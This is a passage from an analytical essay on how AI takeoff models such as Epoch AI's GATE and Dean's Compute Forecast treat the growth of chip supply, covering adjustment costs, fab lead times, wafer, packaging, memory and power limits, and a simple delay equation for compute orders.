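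The feedback from output to chips is also much weaker in GATE. In the FTM, a boom that doubles spending on chips doubles the number of chips. In GATE, a planner who is adding chips at 100% a year and doubles spending gets only 28% more chips, because the higher cost of expanding faster uses up most of the extra spending. GATE doesn't model factories, but its weaker feedback still seems to describe a boom's first years better than the FTM's does.

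GATE's one hard limit on hardware is that usable compute levels off at 2 × 10^38 operations a year, which assumes chips near the best possible energy efficiency using 1% of the energy that the Earth gives off as heat. That is 20 billion times the likely starting stock, so the limit doesn't affect how fast a takeoff begins.

### What the formula counts as expansion

In GATE, the cost of expansion depends on deliveries relative to the stock of chips in use. For real factories, the difficulty depends on this year's output relative to what they were equipped to make. Suppose deliveries have stood at 30% of the stock for years and then triple to 90%. Chipmakers would have to make three times as many chips as the year before with their existing fabs, and GATE allows this for about eleven times the previous spending.

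In the following year the stock of chips is 60% larger, and the same number of chips costs 4.3 times the list price instead of 8.4. The price falls in GATE because the stock has grown. In a real industry it would fall because the new fabs were finished, and it would probably fall further, since existing fabs can keep producing at ordinary cost. GATE tracks labor, ordinary capital, compute, hardware and software efficiency, and the largest training run, but not chip-making capacity, so the stock of chips has to serve as a rough measure of the size of the industry that makes them.

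The formula also counts better chips as expansion. Because g measures operations, a design that doubles the performance of each chip raises g as much as a second set of factories would. Suppose a planner's spending buys deliveries equal to 30% of the stock. If hardware per dollar doubles and spending stays the same, deliveries rise only to 43%, although the same number of chips would have provided 60%. The adjustment cost absorbs more than half of the improvement, even if the existing production lines could make the new design. GATE's limit is too strict on this point, and the error matters most when hardware research is going well.

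### How a building time became a price

*No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021), a policy brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, analyzed the 635 fab projects from which Epoch AI took its two-year timescale. These fabs, built between 1990 and 2020, took an average of 682 days (1.86 years) from the start of construction to the start of production. Japan was the fastest, averaging 584 days, followed by South Korea at 620 and Taiwan at 654. The Americas averaged 736 days and Southeast Asia 781.

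In the United States, building time rose from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 in the 2010s, while the number of new fabs fell from 55 to 22. Over the same period, the number of new fabs in China rose from 14 to 95, and building time there in the 2010s was 675 days. The sample covers every kind of fab, so it doesn't measure how long the most advanced ones take.

VerWey's data also leave out time before construction and after production starts. They exclude permits and other work before construction, and he puts the typical total at two to four years. *Streamlining the Permitting Process for Fab Construction*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), cites a presidential advisory council's finding that permits take 12 to 18 months for larger projects. TechSpot, a technology news site, reports that going from permitting and design to the first wafers takes about 38 months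 in the United States and 34 in Europe, compared with roughly 20 months for one very large fab in Taiwan. VerWey's data also omit the one or two years of trial runs that the Samsung engineer described, which come after the start of production. However, they exclude extensions of existing fabs too, which firms such as Samsung and TSMC often undertake and which may well be quicker.

Epoch AI took the data to mean that chipmakers can expand capacity substantially in just under two years without extreme costs, and it lets users set a anywhere from 1 to 4. Epoch describes the reciprocal of a as the rate at which the stock can grow before adjustment costs become significant, which is 50% a year when a is 2. But at that rate, under the formula, chips cost 3.75 times their list price on average and the last chip costs eight times, so adjustment costs already matter at slower growth rates.

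More fundamentally, the parameter a no longer represents a waiting time. It appears in both multiples only as part of the product ag, so it only sets how much each additional point of speed costs. Doubling a halves the speed the planner gets at any given multiple. Replacing the 2 years with the 38 months that TechSpot gives for the United States would raise the cost of adding 100% to the stock in a year from ten times the list price to 24 times, but the chips would arrive just as soon. The second equation adds hardware to the stock as the planner pays for it, and GATE runs in one-year steps, so an order of any size is delivered in the same step it is placed.

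Construction times also don't show how many fabs chipmakers can build at once, so GATE's exponent is a guess, as Davidson's doubling time was. The form for ordinary capital is quadratic, but AI chips depend on lithography machines, specialized chemicals and packaging that are hard to scale. Epoch AI therefore assumed "substantially steeper" costs and chose an exponent of 4, with a range of 3 to 5. This is a reason to set the exponent above 2, but the choice of 4 isn't based on a measurement. With a at 2, adding 100% to the stock in a year costs 4.3 times the list price at an exponent of 3 and 24 times at an exponent of 5. Across the full range of both parameters, the cost runs from 2.3 to 156 times the list price.

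Epoch AI's documentation gives an intuitive explanation of the timescale, but the arithmetic is wrong. It says that if a is 1 year, costs are quadratic and the planner invests 100% of the stock's value in a year, around 70% of the money is lost to adjustment costs. The formula gives a loss of 27%. If x is the hardware received as a share of the stock, the spending is x + x²/2, which equals 1 when x = 0.73, so the planner keeps 73% of the money. (If the 100% refers to hardware received instead of spending, the loss is 33%.) The documentation seems to swap the share kept with the share lost. By coincidence, the compute defaults of a = 2 and χ = 4 do lose 63% at that rate of spending, so 70% is still a reasonable rough guide to GATE's compute costs.

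### The starting stock

How tight the limit is at the outset depends on how much compute the world already has. GATE assumes that the world was spending about $200 billion a year on AI hardware at the start of the simulation, which Epoch AI derives from roughly $50 billion a quarter at the major AI firms in 2024. Each dollar buys 10^18 operations a year at list price. The size of the existing stock is much less certain, and it makes a large difference:

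| Starting stock (operations per year) | Value at list price | Deliveries from $200 billion, as a share of the stock | Growth after depreciation | Average multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^28 | $10 billion | 128% | 98% | 16 |
| 10^29 | $100 billion | 52% | 22% | 3.9 |
| 3 × 10^29 | $300 billion | 29% | −1% | 2.3 |

The same spending nearly doubles the first stock within a year, and it is not quite enough to replace the failures in the last.

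GATE almost certainly uses the first. Its parameter list has no separate entry for the starting stock, but it does list the compute available to run AI systems at the start of 2025, with a default of 10^28. Software efficiency starts at 1 by definition, so effective and physical compute are the same at that moment. The largest training run adds only 5 × 10^25, or half a percent.

The 10^28 figure comes from two estimates of all the AI hardware in the world, about 10^29 and about 3 × 10^29. Epoch AI cut them by a factor of ten or more because AI developers were unlikely to be able to use all of that hardware for training. The discount may be sensible for training, but the $200 billion buys additions to the whole stock. Dividing by a stock that leaves out most of the hardware makes those additions look far larger, relative to the stock, than they are.

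None of the three rows fits 2024 and 2025 well. In the first, the stock grows quickly, but buyers pay sixteen times the price of an H100, even though that price comes from the same market. In the last, the multiple of 2.3 is easier to believe because the H100 price leaves out buildings, networking and power, but the stock doesn't grow at all in years when the real one was growing very fast. Matching both the price and the growth would take a flatter cost curve than the defaults provide, at least while chipmakers still had production lines to switch over to AI.

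This is a crude test of the formula, but it suggests that GATE's costs are too steep at the speeds of expansion the industry has already reached. It doesn't cover speeds several times higher, where a shortage of fabs might make the true cost curve much steeper than GATE's.

### Twenty-five trillion dollars

GATE's steep cost curve does not keep the planner's spending near what investors actually spend. Potlogea and Ho (2025), who both worked on the model, report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that its optimal AI investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, about 24% of world output and 125 times GATE's starting point of $200 billion. That total covers research as well as hardware.

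The planner pays this cost because full automation is so valuable. Potlogea and Ho put the world's labor compensation at about $50 trillion a year, much of which would go to AI under full automation. Bringing that forward by even one year is worth tens of trillions of dollars. Because the planner knows full automation is coming, it has no reason to wait for early products to earn revenue before investing.

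*GATE* predicts that investment in the supply of compute may exceed 10% of world output. If the planner spends that much, $11 trillion, in the first year, starting from a stock of 10^28, it receives hardware worth $43 billion at list price. The last H100 costs 909 times its list price, or about $27 million. The planner can still buy chips at that price, but a real buyer would have found none left to buy at some point in 2025.

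When Epoch AI released GATE in March 2025, the default settings immediately assigned 20% of world output, nearly $20 trillion a year, to AI development. Epoch's researchers called this unrealistic and blamed the model's assumption that AI systems without bodies can replace workers in every task, when many tasks would need robots or other equipment. Potlogea and Ho suggest other possible reasons why real investors spend less, including fear of regulation or special taxes on AI profits, doubt about the cost of automating physical work, and conformism. They also allow that GATE may be wrong in ways that investors can see, and they could not identify the main cause.

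Two of GATE's optional settings were meant to lower initial investment. The first, the "R&D wedge", makes the planner underrate the returns to research, to imitate firms whose discoveries benefit their rivals. On its own, it barely changes investment in 2025. The second makes the planner unsure how far automation can go. In Potlogea and Ho's version, the planner considers it equally likely that AI will never automate more than 30% of tasks and that it can eventually automate all of them. The planner learns which is true only when compute passes the point where the two paths separate. With both settings on, initial investment falls from 24% of world output to about 15%, mostly because of the uncertainty.

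That is still a huge sum, and because of the fourth root it buys almost as much compute. If hardware's share of the budget stayed the same, a setting that removes more than a third of the spending would cut first-year deliveries by only about an eighth, from 434% of the stock to 381%. GATE can therefore be very wrong about how much the world will invest without being equally wrong about how much compute it gets.

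Potlogea and Ho nevertheless take the result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, setting aside the harms that AI might cause. But GATE leaves out lead times, so its planner can turn another trillion dollars into working chips within a year, which no real investor can do. Part of the gap between $25 trillion and actual spending therefore reflects purchases that nobody could have made. An investor who believed in GATE's payoffs would still have had good reason to order many more fabs, but would have spent the money over several years. Potlogea and Ho could be right that the world invests too little, but the $25 trillion does not measure the shortfall.

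### What the reviewers questioned

Epoch AI published two outside reviews of GATE, and both mention the limit. The economist Ben Golub admired the model and recommended publication. He did not object to using standard functional forms, but he asked for an explanation of why each formula takes the form it does, singling out the adjustment cost for capital. He also called the model's assumptions about adjustment costs controversial.

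His request applies more strongly to compute than to ordinary capital. For ordinary capital, the quadratic form has a long history in economics, and Epoch AI could use published estimates of its timescale. The compute version raises the exponent to 4 and takes its timescale from construction data that measure something else. Golub fairly credits the model with giving critics a specific formula to argue with. They could not have seen the mismatch between the starting stock and the price of an H100 if the model had described its bottlenecks only in words.

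GATE subtracts the entire adjustment cost from world output, as if the industry had used up labor and materials worth that much. But Epoch AI justifies the steep exponent partly by saying that buyers may have to pay large premiums to get chips quickly, and a premium is income for the seller. If Nvidia doubles its prices, its shareholders can spend the proceeds, and the world as a whole is no poorer. Some of the adjustment cost surely would be real, such as overtime, rushed construction and the use of older, less suitable factories. But when the planner pays 253 times the list price, it is hard to imagine what real costs would make up the excess. Counting premiums as lost output makes fast expansion look more expensive to society than it is, while a fixed number of lithography machines would make part of that expansion impossible at any price.

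After about three hours with the paper, Greenblatt could not tell whether AI in the model can change how fast companies build fabs, either by automating the work or, once it is far beyond human ability, by bypassing the existing chip industry. He listed this with other questions about AI's effect on research. He thought GATE's handling of them amounted to ignoring superhuman performance, and he called the assumptions fatal.

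In GATE, the timescale a and the exponent χ stay constant throughout a run, so AI never lowers the cost of expanding the compute stock quickly. AI can still add to the stock by raising output, which gives the planner more to spend, and better chip designs also help. A user can represent a breakthrough in manufacturing by choosing a smaller a or a lower χ, but the change then applies from the first year, before AI could have caused it. If AI cut a from 2 years to 6 months, the planner could expand the stock four times as fast at the same cost multiple.

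Constant costs seem a tolerable approximation for the first two or three years after AI automates office work, given the Samsung engineer's estimate of three or four extra points of growth in fab output. Later, with robots on building sites and AI running the toolmakers, a fixed timescale taken from fabs built between 1990 and 2020 is hard to defend. GATE simulates decades, so it uses that timescale well beyond the period that evidence supports.

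### How Epoch AI wants the model used

Epoch AI's guide to the interactive version presents GATE's results as conditional forecasts, which show what follows if the assumptions and parameter values hold, rather than as the organization's own forecasts. The guide recommends GATE for studying the broad pattern of AI automation in a world where AI improves only through more computation and better algorithms, and describes the model's numbers as much more uncertain and unreliable.

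Epoch AI also warns that some results may be calculation errors. GATE searches for the planner's best plan by improving a first guess until it can find nothing better, and for some parameter values this search fails. Epoch AI recommends changing the parameters slightly whenever a result looks strange, to see whether the result changes a lot. One of Greenblatt's runs never finished. A result from an extreme adjustment-cost exponent may therefore come from a failed search rather than from the model's economics.

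GATE's developers consider the adjustment cost highly uncertain and doubt that any cost curve of this kind is enough. Electricity supply, advanced chip-making capacity and other infrastructure could limit compute growth in ways that rising costs don't capture. The developers think that modeling these limits directly could substantially change the model's projections of when and how widely AI is deployed.

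## Limits counted in chips, wafers and power

Some forecasters estimate these limits directly, based on how many AI chips the world's factories can make each year and how much power data centers will have for them. A takeoff model can then use the result as its capacity parameter.

Epoch AI tracks three inputs to AI chips: wafers from TSMC's most advanced production lines, high-bandwidth memory, and wafers for CoWoS, TSMC's advanced packaging. Electric power is a fourth input.

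### The smallest of several limits

Every chip needs some of each input, so the scarcest input sets the number of chips:

chips added = smallest of (W × s × d, P × k, M ÷ m, G ÷ g)

compute added = chips added × operations per chip

W is the number of advanced wafers made in a year, s is the share of them that goes to AI, and d is the number of working chips per wafer. P is the number of packaging wafers, and k is the number of chips that fit on each. M is the supply of memory stacks, and m is the number each chip needs. G is new data-center power, and g is the power each chip draws, including its share of the cooling. Increasing any input other than the scarcest doesn't raise the limit on chips.

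Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025) provides enough numbers to work through the year 2026. He wrote it for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose scenario *AI 2027* describes AI far surpassing human researchers by the end of 2027. He measures silicon in dies (the pieces of a wafer that become chips) the size of the one in Nvidia's H100.

TSMC made about 2.5 million wafers on its two most advanced kinds of production line in 2023. Each wafer could yield about 28 working H100-sized dies, or 70 million in all, and AI chips used only 3% of that capacity. Dean projects that wafer capacity will grow by about 15% a year, which gives 3.8 million wafers and 106 million dies in 2026. Packaging and memory allow far fewer. He estimates that AI chip output was 5.5 million dies in 2024 and assumes that packaging and memory each let it grow by a factor of 1.65 a year, which gives 15 million in 2026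 (his table has 16 million). The lowest of the three limits applies, so the limit for 2026 is 16 million dies.

Dean expects a die made in 2026 to do 1.64 times the work of an H100 of the same size. The year's output therefore equals about 25 million H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that could do the same arithmetic. After subtracting retired chips, the world's stock grows from 18 to 40 million H100-equivalents, and its power draw grows from 15 to 29 gigawatts (GW). If only 10 GW of new data-center power opened that year instead of 14, power would be the smallest limit. The stock would grow by about 16 million instead of 22 million, and the remaining chips would be stored in warehouses.

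Dean's forecast can't produce that outcome, because he calculates power use from the number of chips and doesn't limit the number of chips by the power available. He does compare the total with the grid, and finds that AI in the United States would use about 50 GW at the end of 2027, around 3.5% of the country's generating capacity. This suggests there would be enough electricity, but it doesn't show how fast utilities can connect new sites.

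A Stanford course page on AI compute applies the weakest-link idea to growth rates instead of quantities. It lists annual growth of 45% for chip production, 35% for networks, 28% for memory bandwidth and 15% for energy, and puts the growth of usable compute at 15%. This calculation is valid only if energy is already the scarcest input. In Dean's forecast, wafers grow the slowest, also at 15% a year, but they don't limit AI chip production for the first several years because AI starts out using so few of them.

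The number of years depends on s, the share of wafers that AI can get. If AI could take every advanced wafer, chip output growing by 65% a year would reach the wafer limit in about 2031. If it could take half, the date would be 2029, and if a quarter, 2027. Dean expects wafers to become the constraint after 2027, although by his own figures AI would then be using only about a fifth of them. The rest go into phones, laptops and other products, whose makers AI companies might outbid. Deloitte's *Semiconductor industry outlook* estimates that AI chips bring in about half of the chip industry's revenue from less than 0.2% of the units it sells, so buyers of AI chips can evidently pay a great deal. The wafer limit therefore depends on prices and contracts as well as on physical capacity.

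### Where the growth rates come from

Dean's forecast for the whole world multiplies two rates. Performance per unit of chip area improves 1.35-fold a year, which is Epoch AI's historical trend, and the total area of AI chips grows 1.65-fold a year, so total performance grows about 2.25-fold a year. Dean checks the first rate against Nvidia's plans. He expects the Rubin chip to do six times as much arithmetic as an H100 with 2.4 times the silicon, which is 2.5 times the performance per unit of area in three years and almost exactly the trend.

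| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips made (millions of H100-sized dies) | 3 | 5.5 | 9 | 16 | 25 |
| AI chips made (millions of H100-equivalents) | 2 | 5 | 11 | 25 | 60 |
| Stock at year's end (millions of H100-equivalents) | 4 | 8.5 | 18 | 40 | 100 |
| Data-center power for AI (GW) | 5 | 9 | 15 | 29 | 62 |

The 1.65 figure is partly a judgment. TSMC's packaging capacity grew 2.5-fold from 2023 to 2024, and the company had announced growth of 1.6 times a year through 2026. Dean thought it would beat its plans and double capacity each year, then divided by 1.2 because newer chips are harder to package. Dean treated memory the same way. Production had also grown 2.5-fold in 2024, and SK Hynix, the largest maker, projected demand growth of 1.6 times a year, but Dean again assumed a doubling and divided by 1.2. The two adjustments nearly cancel out, so rejecting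 both would hardly change the forecast.

AI adds very little hardware in this forecast. Dean expects AI companies to automate the design of specialized chips in 2027, and he raises that year's performance per unit of area from 2.2 times the H100's to 2.4 times. That is about 9% more compute, even though AI research speeds up enormously in the scenario. This makes sense given lead times, since nearly all the chips that enter service in 2027 come from factories and designs that already existed.

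A single company's compute can grow faster than the world's total. Dean forecasts that the leading AI company's share of the world's compute will rise from about 5% to 15–20%, so its own compute grows 3.4-fold a year and its data centers draw about 10 GW by the end of 2027. As with the largest training run in the Full Takeoff Model, factories don't limit the growth that comes from a rising share. The 10 GW forecast has held up rather well so far. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, OpenAI's internal forecast is for "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.9 GW in 2025.

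The year before Dean's forecast, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* addressed the narrower question of how large a single training run the chip supply would allow in 2030. It also found that packaging and high-bandwidth memory were the current constraints. Epoch AI based its estimate on manufacturers' expansion plans and improvements in chips, and set aside chips for rival developers and for serving users. It estimated that 100 million H100-equivalents could go to training, with a range of 20 million to 400 million. The central estimate is enough for a run of 9 × 10^29 operations. If the whole twentyfold range came from differences in growth compounded over six years, the highest and lowest annual growth factors would differ by a factor of only about 1.65.

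The AI Futures Model, the AI Futures Project's takeoff simulation, takes physical compute as an input that the modelers set in advance. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the post that introduced it, counts the compute of the leading AI developer and splits it in fixed proportions between training, experiments and running automated programmers. The modelers projected slower growth in that developer's compute and workforce than they had at the time of *AI 2027*, and the two changes together made their projected date for full automation of coding about a year later. They also warned that growth might slow further as chip production, investment and energy reached their limits.

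The developers revised their forecasts three times in 2026, mostly for reasons unrelated to chips. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved the dates earlier because AI systems had become better at long programming tasks. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added new ways to estimate how much effective compute is needed to fully automate coding. It also added a simulation of the training run that turns better software into a better model, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) concluded that AI able to replace every human researcher at an AI company would probably arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. The new evidence was an estimate of how much AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic.

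### The scarce inputs in 2026

Forecasters have misjudged packaging more clearly than any other input. Creative Strategies' *In 2023-2024 We Weren't Bullish Enough* describes a 2023 industry forecast that a packaging shortage was unlikely after 2024. A January 2025 forecast put TSMC's capacity at more than 80,000 CoWoS wafers a month by the end of that year, about three times the estimate made in 2023 for the same date. Even so, in July 2026 TSMC described packaging as tight enough to limit its customers' growth.

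Tom's Hardware's *Semiconductor industry enters giga cycle as AI infrastructure spending reshapes demand* reports that CoWoS capacity is projected to grow by more than 60% during 2026. Starting from 80,000 wafers a month, that would mean about 128,000 a month by December and roughly 1.25 million over the year. Demand is growing at a similar pace. Digital Citizen's *AMD CoWoS Demand Could Surge in 2027* cites an estimate that Nvidia will need about 1.2 million CoWoS wafers in 2027, 57% more than in 2026. AI processors also face new competition for this capacity from AMD's next server CPU, which may need 270,000 wafers in 2027, up from 50,000. That increase is about half the size of Nvidia's.

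Most public figures for high-bandwidth memory are in dollars. Tom's Hardware gives a forecast of more than $100 billion in revenue by 2030, up from about $16 billion in 2024, or roughly 36% growth a year. Rising prices would account for some of that growth, so the number of memory stacks may grow more slowly. Each new generation of this memory also takes a larger share of memory makers' wafers than ordinary memory does, so its expansion partly displaces other products.

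Dean thought it very unlikely that advanced logic wafers, which carry processors, would constrain AI chips before 2028, but they seem to have become scarce earlier. *Chip Manufacturing Constraints as a Structural Barrier to Orbital Compute*, an unsigned research compilation, cites the analysis firm SemiAnalysis as saying that TSMC's 3-nanometer lines would run above their rated capacity in the second half of 2026. It also reports that TSMC put demand for advanced wafers at about three times what it can supply. Both figures are second-hand. A plausible reason for the mismatch is that Dean added 5-nanometer and 3-nanometer capacity together, although he expected the Rubin chips to need 3-nanometer lines.

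Dylan Patel, founder of SemiAnalysis, said in a 2026 interview reported by Longport that clean rooms, the dust-free halls where chipmakers install their tools, were the biggest bottleneck for 2026 and 2027. He expected the bottleneck to shift later to ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. According to Capital Regime Intelligence's industry newsletter, *Weekly AI Bottleneck Intelligence*, ASML plans to raise its capacity to build standard EUV machines by about 30% in 2027.

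When ASML delivers 30% more machines a year, chip output grows by less than 30%, because most of the machines in use were delivered in earlier years. Suppose chipmakers already had 400 machines. Delivering 60 in a year would increase the installed number by 15%, and delivering 78 would increase it by 19.5%. These quantities are made up, but the relation holds whenever the installed machines far outnumber a year's deliveries. The compilation on orbital compute, drawing on Patel, puts the ceiling at about 100 machines a year by 2030.

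### Where the order books end

For the next two or three years, a capacity forecast largely describes equipment and buildings that companies have ordered but not yet put into service. This makes it the only method so far that treats lead times properly, at least over that span. If investors doubled their spending tomorrow, the Full Takeoff Model and GATE would both add chips immediately. A forecast in physical units would add none for 2027, which is close to what would happen. The machines for most of that year's output are already in place or on order, and Epoch AI estimates in *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* that a major fab upgrade takes about two years.

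This pipeline may be less firm than it looks. A packaging forecast made only two years ahead was off by a factor of three because TSMC could add packaging lines much faster than anyone can add fabs. Existing orders limit capacity tightly where equipment is slow to build and loosely elsewhere, so how far ahead a capacity figure can be trusted depends on the input.

Past the last orders, somebody has to assume how fast capacity grows, and each forecast reaches that point at a different date:

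| Forecast | Made in | Runs to | Announced plans cover roughly | Growth after that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 2030 | to 2026 | a range wide enough to give 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents |
| Dean | April 2025 | 2027, with a remark on later years | to 2026 | chip output 1.65 times a year in 2027, then about 1.25 |
| AI Futures Model | December 2025, revised 2026 | the 2050s and beyond | to 2028 | slowing, on a path set in advance |
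| Europe 2031 | 2026 | 2031 | to 2028 | total power slowing toward 1.25 times a year |

Dean's rate for the years after 2027 matches Davidson's 22% ceiling (1.25 times a year), and both add chip improvements on top. Davidson at least averaged several kinds of evidence, while Dean states his figure in a single sentence about wafer limits without deriving it, so the agreement is weak confirmation. It does show that a capacity forecast becomes a growth ceiling beyond the period covered by existing orders.

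Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, written for a scenario about Europe's place in AI, shows how much that ceiling matters. It reports that the AI Futures Project's 2025 forecast reached 435 GW by 2030. In Dean's forecast, new chips add 33 GW in 2027. If that annual addition then grew at his slower rate of 1.25-fold a year, and power per unit of chip area stayed the same, the total would be about 220 GW in 2030 even if no old chips were retired. The twofold difference comes entirely from the three years after 2027.

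The AI Futures Project has since lowered its figure for 2030 to 300 GW, according to a preview copy of the same Europe 2031 page. The scenario's own forecast extends that by one year with a logistic curve, which rises steeply and then levels off, and reaches 373 GW for 2031, 1.24 times the 2030 figure. The published page attributes the slowdown to lithography, but the exact number comes from the shape of the curve.

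Europe 2031 does test its forecast against the supply of lithography machines. Building on an estimate by Patel, it assumes about 700 EUV machines by 2031, which could in theory make chips drawing 780 to 870 GW from 2026 onward. If half of that capacity went to AI, the result would be 390 to 430 GW, just above the forecast. At 40% it would be 312 to 348 GW and the forecast would be impossible, so the outcome again depends on s. The test is still useful because it ties a distant forecast to a number of machines that can be checked against ASML's output.

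A fixed path can also understate hardware growth after existing orders run out. In the AI Futures Model, automating research never produces more chips, however long the simulation runs. That is about right for a takeoff in 2027, the year in which its developers now expect full automation of AI research, because the hardware for it is mostly on order. It is badly wrong for a takeoff in the 2040s. The developers think the model gives too low a chance of takeoffs shorter than ten years because it leaves out AI's effect on hardware research, hardware production and the wider economy. Partly for this reason, Lifland raised his own estimate of the chance that superintelligence would arrive within three years of fully automated coding from 43% to 60%.

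The International Energy Agency describes the same pattern for electricity. *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that bottlenecks are making the most aggressive near-term scenarios less likely, but that investment in relieving them could produce higher growth after 2030. Europe 2031's curve, in which the growth rate only falls, leaves out this possible rise.

### When chips stop being alike

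All of these forecasts convert many kinds of hardware into one unit, and *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* argues that this no longer works. A single trend line made sense while nearly all AI hardware was one kind of processor improving predictably. Designers are now pursuing several kinds with different bottlenecks. Some chips hold their data in SRAM, a fast memory built into the processor, and need no high-bandwidth memory. A forecast limited by high-bandwidth memory is therefore almost no help in estimating how many of those chips the world can make.

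Cerebras makes a processor that occupies an entire wafer. By Dean's figures, it can read its memory about 200 times as fast as the 28 H100s that would fit on a wafer of the same size, but it has less than a fiftieth of their memory. The Cerebras processor suits fast responses from small models and the H100s suit running large ones, so neither is simply more compute than the other. Dean switches units when he estimates how many AI researchers could run at once. The chip he imagines for 2027 equals 100 H100s in arithmetic and 200 in memory speed.

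The choice of unit can also change comparisons between countries. Europe 2031 puts China's share of the world's AI compute at about 11.5% in gigawatts but about 5% in H100-equivalents, because Chinese chips use more electricity for the same work.

The smallest-of-several-limits rule also fails when chips differ in design. Suppose there is enough high-bandwidth memory for 10 million standard chips and enough wafers for 15 million. The rule gives 10 million. But if a second design doesn't need that memory, its makers can use the leftover wafers, bringing the total to 15 million. The calculation then has to divide each input among the designs, and a forecast based on one average chip will be too low. The second design may have its own limit, such as power. Deloitte describes a recent product that replaces high-bandwidth memory with a cheaper kind but needs 370 kilowatts per rack, almost three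 times as much as the same company's training version.

The objection is strongest against limits based on memory and packaging, which a chip designer can avoid, and weaker against limits based on wafers. Wu (2026), in *AI Server Compute ASIC Shipments to Triple by 2027*, expects shipments of custom AI chips to triple, and the most advanced of these need the same fabs and lithography machines as Nvidia's chips. Chips that keep their data in SRAM use even more wafer area per gigabyte.

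## What a lead time does that a growth limit does not

Once existing orders run out, capacity forecasts also limit how fast capacity can grow, as the Full Takeoff Model and GATE do from the start. Using such a limit assumes that a long lead time has roughly the same effect as a low maximum growth rate. This is true for an industry that has long grown at a steady pace, but the effects differ when demand changes suddenly, as it would in a takeoff.

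### The smallest model with a wait

Suppose buyers order new compute every year in proportion to the stock they already have, and each order arrives after L years. With Q again for the compute stock and δ for depreciation,

yearly change in Q(t) = r × Q(t − L) − δ × Q(t)

where r is the year's orders per unit of stock. If r is 2, buyers order twice the existing stock every year. Today's deliveries depend on how large the stock was when buyers placed the orders. Setting L to zero gives back the ordinary accumulation rule.

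Now suppose the stock grows at a steady continuous rate g. Then L years ago it was e^(−gL) times its present size, and deliveries per unit of today's stock are r × e^(−gL). Deliveries have to cover growth and also replace failures, so

g + δ = r × e^(−gL)

Since g appears on both sides, the quickest way to solve this is by trial and error. With r = 2 and δ = 0.3:

| Wait (L) | Continuous growth rate (g) | Growth factor per year | Doubling time |
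|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1.70 | 5.5 | 5 months |
| 1 year | 0.70 | 2.0 | 1 year |
| 2 years | 0.475 | 1.6 | 1.5 years |
| 4 years | 0.30 | 1.35 | 2.3 years |

A lead time lowers growth because the stock keeps growing between order and delivery, so each order is smaller relative to the stock when it arrives. At a continuous growth rate of 0.475 a year, the stock grows by a factor of 2.6 over a two-year lead time, so a year's orders for twice the current stock add only about 77% to the stock they join. Ordering more also has diminishing returns. With the two-year lead time, doubling the orders raises the growth rate from 0.475 to 0.695, and ordering ten times as much raises it to 1.27. Without a lead time, doubling the orders would raise it from 1.70 to 3.70.

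In steady growth, then, a lead time implies a growth limit that a modeler can copy. A growth ceiling of 47.5% reproduces the third row exactly. But that number depends on r as well as the lead time. At 30% depreciation, Davidson's 22% is equally consistent with a two-year wait and yearly orders of 81% of the stock, or a four-year wait and yearly orders of 125%. The two cases look the same in steady growth but would respond very differently to a boom.

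### When demand jumps

Suppose a compute stock of 100 has long grown at 22% a year with a two-year lead time, and demand then jumps as it does at Davidson's wake-up. Buyers had been ordering 81% of the stock each year. They now order 200%, which supports 47.5% annual growth in the long run. The table compares this case with a 47.5% growth limit that takes effect immediately. Its last column shows what happens if buyers order 400% of the stock each year instead.

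| Years after the leap | Ceiling of 47.5% | Two-year wait, orders of 200% | Two-year wait, orders of 400% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 161 | 125 | 125 |
| 2 | 259 | 155 | 155 |
| 3 | 416 | 309 | 504 |
| 4 | 669 | 471 | 857 |

After two years the ceiling overstates compute by 67%, because deliveries in those years are fixed by orders that buyers placed before the leap. In the third year the first large orders arrive and the stock doubles, while the ceiling permits a rise of only 61%. Growth drops to 52% in the fourth year, because deliveries still reflect the stock's slow growth two years earlier, and then settles near 61%.

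With orders of 200%, the stock stays about 29% below the ceiling path, or eight or nine months behind it, however long the simulation runs. A ceiling can therefore have the right long-run growth rate and still give the wrong amount of compute in every year after the leap.

With orders of 400%, the growth ceiling ends up understating the stock, which passes the ceiling path about six months after the first large deliveries and is 28% higher by the fourth year. Suppliers might not be able to accept orders that large, since toolmakers and chipmakers have lead times of their own. Some slack in existing factories would also let a little of the extra compute arrive early. But a physical delay, unlike a ceiling, lets the stock jump once the factories open.

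How much this matters depends on when AI needs the chips. In an eighteen-month takeoff, the growth limit allows 47% too much hardware at the end, and the feedback loop compounds the surplus. In a five-year takeoff with suppliers responding fully, the same limit may allow too little. Lowering it to 22% would make it exactly right for the first two years but much less accurate after that. A limit that changed from year to year could reproduce any path, but the modeler would need the delay equation, or something like it, to know which path to use.

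### Ordering ahead

An industry can avoid the two-year gap only by ordering before the demand arrives. How far ahead follows from the fact that today's orders are the deliveries of L years from now. If deliveries are to grow by a factor G each year,

orders today = deliveries today × G^L

| Yearly growth of deliveries | Orders for a 2-year wait | Orders for a 4.5-year wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25-fold | 1.6 times current deliveries | 2.7 times |
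| 1.65-fold | 2.7 times | 9.5 times |
| 2.2-fold | 4.8 times | 35 times |

The bottom row is close to Dean's forecast for the total performance of each year's AI chips, and the middle row is his figure for their total area. Existing production lines can often make better designs, so the middle row better indicates how much factory capacity the industry has to order. Two years is about the construction time in VerWey's data, and four and a half years is reasonable for an American fab, counting from the first permit to the end of trial runs.

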